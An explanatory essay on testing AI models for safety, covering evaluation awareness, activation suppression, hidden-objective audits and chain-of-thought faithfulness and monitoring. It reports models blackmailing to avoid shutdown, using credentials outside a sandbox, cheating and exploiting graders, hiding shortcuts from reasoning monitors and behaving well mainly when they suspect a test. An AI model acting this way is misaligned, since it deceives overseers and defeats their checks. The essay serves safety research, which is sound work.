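Inspecting the agents' internals could also have misled people. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents' two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, had learned different goals. The critic assigned high value to a location, while the actor just moved right. An auditor who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour in some levels.

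More varied training largely fixed the problem. Goals generalised much better when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Researchers had to think of varying the coin's position, but they didn't have to specify the agents' internal structure.

Sometimes the training data don't determine which behaviour would be right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward would have been the same for either goal.

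### Models that recognise tests

A language model's good behaviour in tests may depend on signs that it is being tested, which would be absent in use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers ran the model on about 52,000 prompts that tempted it to act deceptively in its own interest, for instance by blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down. It acted deceptively in this way twice. If the prompts were a random sample of the situations it would face, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 8,000. But the model was also much more likely than its predecessors to consider that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict.

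Models don't always mention suspecting that they are being tested. When auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a system it had trained to translate a model's activations into plain English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translations showed signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned it in most of them. The translations also come from a model, so they could be wrong, but they suggest that counting written suspicions underestimates how often models recognize tests.

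Models also suspect a test more often when they are being tested than in real use. In a November 2026 study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57–83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the figure was 4.6–23.5% in real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Models evidently fail to suspect some tests and mistake some real use for a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, some of its good behaviour will carry over to real use by accident, but much of it won't.

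A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently as a result. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to score how far test awareness influenced each transcript. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the internal evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of transcripts reached this score, but that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

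Anthropic also ran the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table shows these results alongside the awareness scores.

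| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios in which the model used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score but behaved very differently in the sandbox. So more frequent test recognition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though the two columns come from different tests and recognition may have varied between them.

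A small outside experiment gives more reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2.

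peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 in environments designed to tempt it. But it seemed about as likely to exploit weak graders or overstate its results. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to behave well in recognisable traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as an instruction, since someone who learns that a test measures behaviour could infer that cheating isn't allowed.

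### Suppressing the thought of a test

Researchers can test more directly how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by changing the activations that represent that recognition. The specification is that whether the model thinks it is being tested must not affect whether it does harm. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

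Anthropic's researchers suppress the internal directions that track a model's awareness of being tested, much like the edit that removed race and gender from hiring models. They then repeat the behavioural tests. If the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on that awareness, the model shouldn't behave worse.

Suppressing evaluation awareness made Claude Opus 4.6 behave slightly worse. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and limited effects on other evaluations. The results were similar for Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made that model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, it behaved better overall than two earlier models did without it. In Claude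 Opus 4.7, however, suppression increased deception more sharply than in earlier models, which Anthropic called moderately concerning.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or it may use its suspicion that a scenario is artificial to recognise misuse, in real use as well as in tests. For example, someone who claims to be a safety inspector but tells an implausible story might be a tester or a criminal, and a cautious model should refuse either way. The strict rule would forbid the model from using this suspicion even when it helps, just as banning sex as an input could make a model worse at predicting breast cancer.

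A small effect is also weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter. thezvi points out that suppression in Opus 4.6 reduced how often the model mentioned a test but did little to reduce its unspoken awareness. If most of that awareness remained, the experiment couldn't show what the model would do without it.

### Why training might produce conditional good behaviour

In Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, the explanation is about incentives. Suppose breaking a safety rule earns an agent an extra reward $g$, a monitor catches the violation with probability $p$, and the penalty is $c$. Breaking the rule pays on average when

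$$g > pc.$$

If breaking a rule earns an extra reward of 10, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only 5. Training on reward then favours breaking the rule. A monitor that catches three in ten would reverse this, but further training may make the agent better at avoiding detection, which lowers the detection rate again. Separate alignment training might not help if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary tasks, because the agent could learn to follow the rules only during that training.

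This argument is about what reward favours, so it doesn't show that any particular model has learned such a condition. An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 comes closer to showing this. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model then cheated on other graded tasks, but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet at least as reliably as the ordinary model. It would do both when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

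The model behaved worse when it expected to be graded, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Testing its outputs was enough to find the problem, without access to its internals, but only if the test had a visible grader. The testers therefore needed a hypothesis about what the model's good behaviour depended on.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a bad objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents about many supposed flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. After being trained to exploit some of these flaws, it exploited others as well. It also learned not to reveal this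 objective when asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could inspect its activations and training data, and all three identified the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed.

This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but it is weaker evidence about internal mechanisms than the three-to-one result suggests. The successful teams had the training data as well as the activations, and the data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. Only one team had restricted access, so we also can't tell how often such teams would fail.

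The audit didn't test the model against a causal specification, either. The teams were looking for the cause of odd behaviour. Internal access helped them generate hypotheses, which they could then check with ordinary prompts. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents to find.

### Does written reasoning cause the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives researchers a simple specification with three variables: the question $Q$, the written reasoning $T$ and the answer $A$. The reasoning should affect the answer, and nothing important in the question should affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. Suppose $q$ and $q'$ are the same question with and without a hint. If the reasoning is fixed at $t$, adding the hint should then change nothing:

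$$A_{T \leftarrow t}(q) = A_{T \leftarrow t}(q').$$

Researchers can read and replace $T$ directly, so unlike most internal variables, it needs no learned mapping. They still have to assume that its words mean what they appear to mean.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to test whether the reasoning affected the answer. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On the easier questions, the model often seemed to have its answer before reasoning.

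OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did a similar experiment on safety. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's models to remove or add the thought that the situation was a test. The Decoder reports that the models took covert actions more often when the thought was removed and less often when it was added. The written reasoning therefore affected behaviour, as did the models' belief that they were being tested. The rule about tests failed here because the reasoning influenced behaviour as it should.

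Other studies check whether the reasoning leaves something out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications.

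These figures don't show that the hint bypassed the reasoning the rest of the time. In 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can change the written steps without the model mentioning it. For example, a hint that the answer is 12 might lead a model to try a method that gives 12. The hint then affects the answer through the text, as the specification requires, but a reader still wouldn't know about the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful by the hint test were classed as faithful by other measures.

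A model's reasoning can cause its answer without fully explaining it. For safety, a monitor needs enough of an explanation to notice a problem, but more text doesn't always help. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. It missed 51% when it also received the other model's full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records, and that in other studies reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems.

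### When training changes what the model writes

Developers may be tempted to penalise bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning (further details are in Google's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

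The model wasn't taking fewer shortcuts overall, either. A passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives a 26% relative increase in solution features associated with shortcuts. If those features track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

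ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent* describes how OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025. A model trained against bad thoughts stopped writing them down but continued to cheat. Google cites its own run as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Similarly, in interchange intervention training, a developer who trains on a structural test can no longer treat a high score on that test as independent evidence.

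Some training can make the reasoning more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt had influenced them. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded wrong answers suggested by other cues. Afterwards, these models exploited the cues undetected in 6% of responses, compared with 88% for models without the initial training. The method makes exploitation much easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

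Written reasoning is most useful for monitoring when a model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that the architecture of current models forces them to write out hard reasoning, but that may be changing. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing detailed steps. The causes include architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, so the text may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. OpenAI's researchers add that a model's ability to control its reasoning doesn't prove that it is deceptive. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors.

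### No specification for a good assistant

All of these experiments test a small part of what people want from an AI assistant. For addition, the specification gives the right output after every swap, but nobody can write such a specification for an honest or harmless assistant.

A specification of honesty might start with two variables, what the model believes and what it tells the user, and require them to match. For a simple fact, such as which language people speak in a city, researchers can sometimes swap the belief and check that the statement changes. It's much harder to specify what an assistant should say when it believes a user's business plan is weak, because an honest reply might list every flaw, mention only the worst one or begin by asking a question. Harmlessness is harder still to specify, because the right answer to a question about poisons depends on who is asking and why.

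Anthropic's constitution describes the intended behaviour in prose, which is useful for training and for judging answers. But it doesn't specify exactly what the output should be after a swap. The internal variables aren't obvious either, and Bellot and colleagues proved that nobody can infer from an agent's behaviour alone how harmful it expects its decisions to be.

Researchers can test only requirements that cover part of a model's causal structure. For example, suppressing test awareness shouldn't increase deception, the presence of a grader shouldn't affect whether a model helps terrorists, and changing the reasoning should change the action. An assistant could meet all three requirements and still give dangerous medical advice because it was wrong about a drug. It could also fail one harmlessly, for instance by ignoring its written reasoning on a question too easy to need any.

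### One check among several

Few people think that current methods for looking inside models can certify them as safe, because the requirements are partial and the tests imperfect. People disagree mostly about how much these methods could improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued against relying on interpretability to do this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025).

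Nanda's main reason is that it is hard to show something is absent. Current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers who find no sign of deception may have looked for the wrong representation. Failed searches for causal structure have the same weakness. Nanda also thinks behavioural tests are unreliable for very capable models. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability, rather than expecting any one of them to be conclusive.

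Companies already work roughly this way. Help Net Security lists monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research as Anthropic's sources of evidence about Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google combines training, monitors that read reasoning and actions, and a response team. The same post quotes reasoning in which Argon decides against an act of sabotage because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. An output test would count this as good behaviour, even though the reason the model gives would no longer apply if it thought nobody would write the paper.

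Advocates of a larger role for interpretability can reply that the methods aren't interchangeable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said it is increasingly hard to distinguish a well-aligned model from one that is merely responding to the test. If a model recognises tests, adding more behavioural tests won't help much, because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous models will get past all three, but if they all miss the same models, 10% will.

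A similar problem can arise when one model judges another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The criticism shows that some conclusions were more confident than the methods justified, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

An internal check could therefore be valuable even if it misses more faults than a behavioural one, as long as it misses different faults. Nanda's argument is compatible with this, since he objects to certification, not to the use of internal evidence. To measure how much the missed faults overlap, researchers need models whose faults they already know. More audits like the one by Marks and colleagues could help, especially if some teams had the activations but not the training data, and others the reverse.
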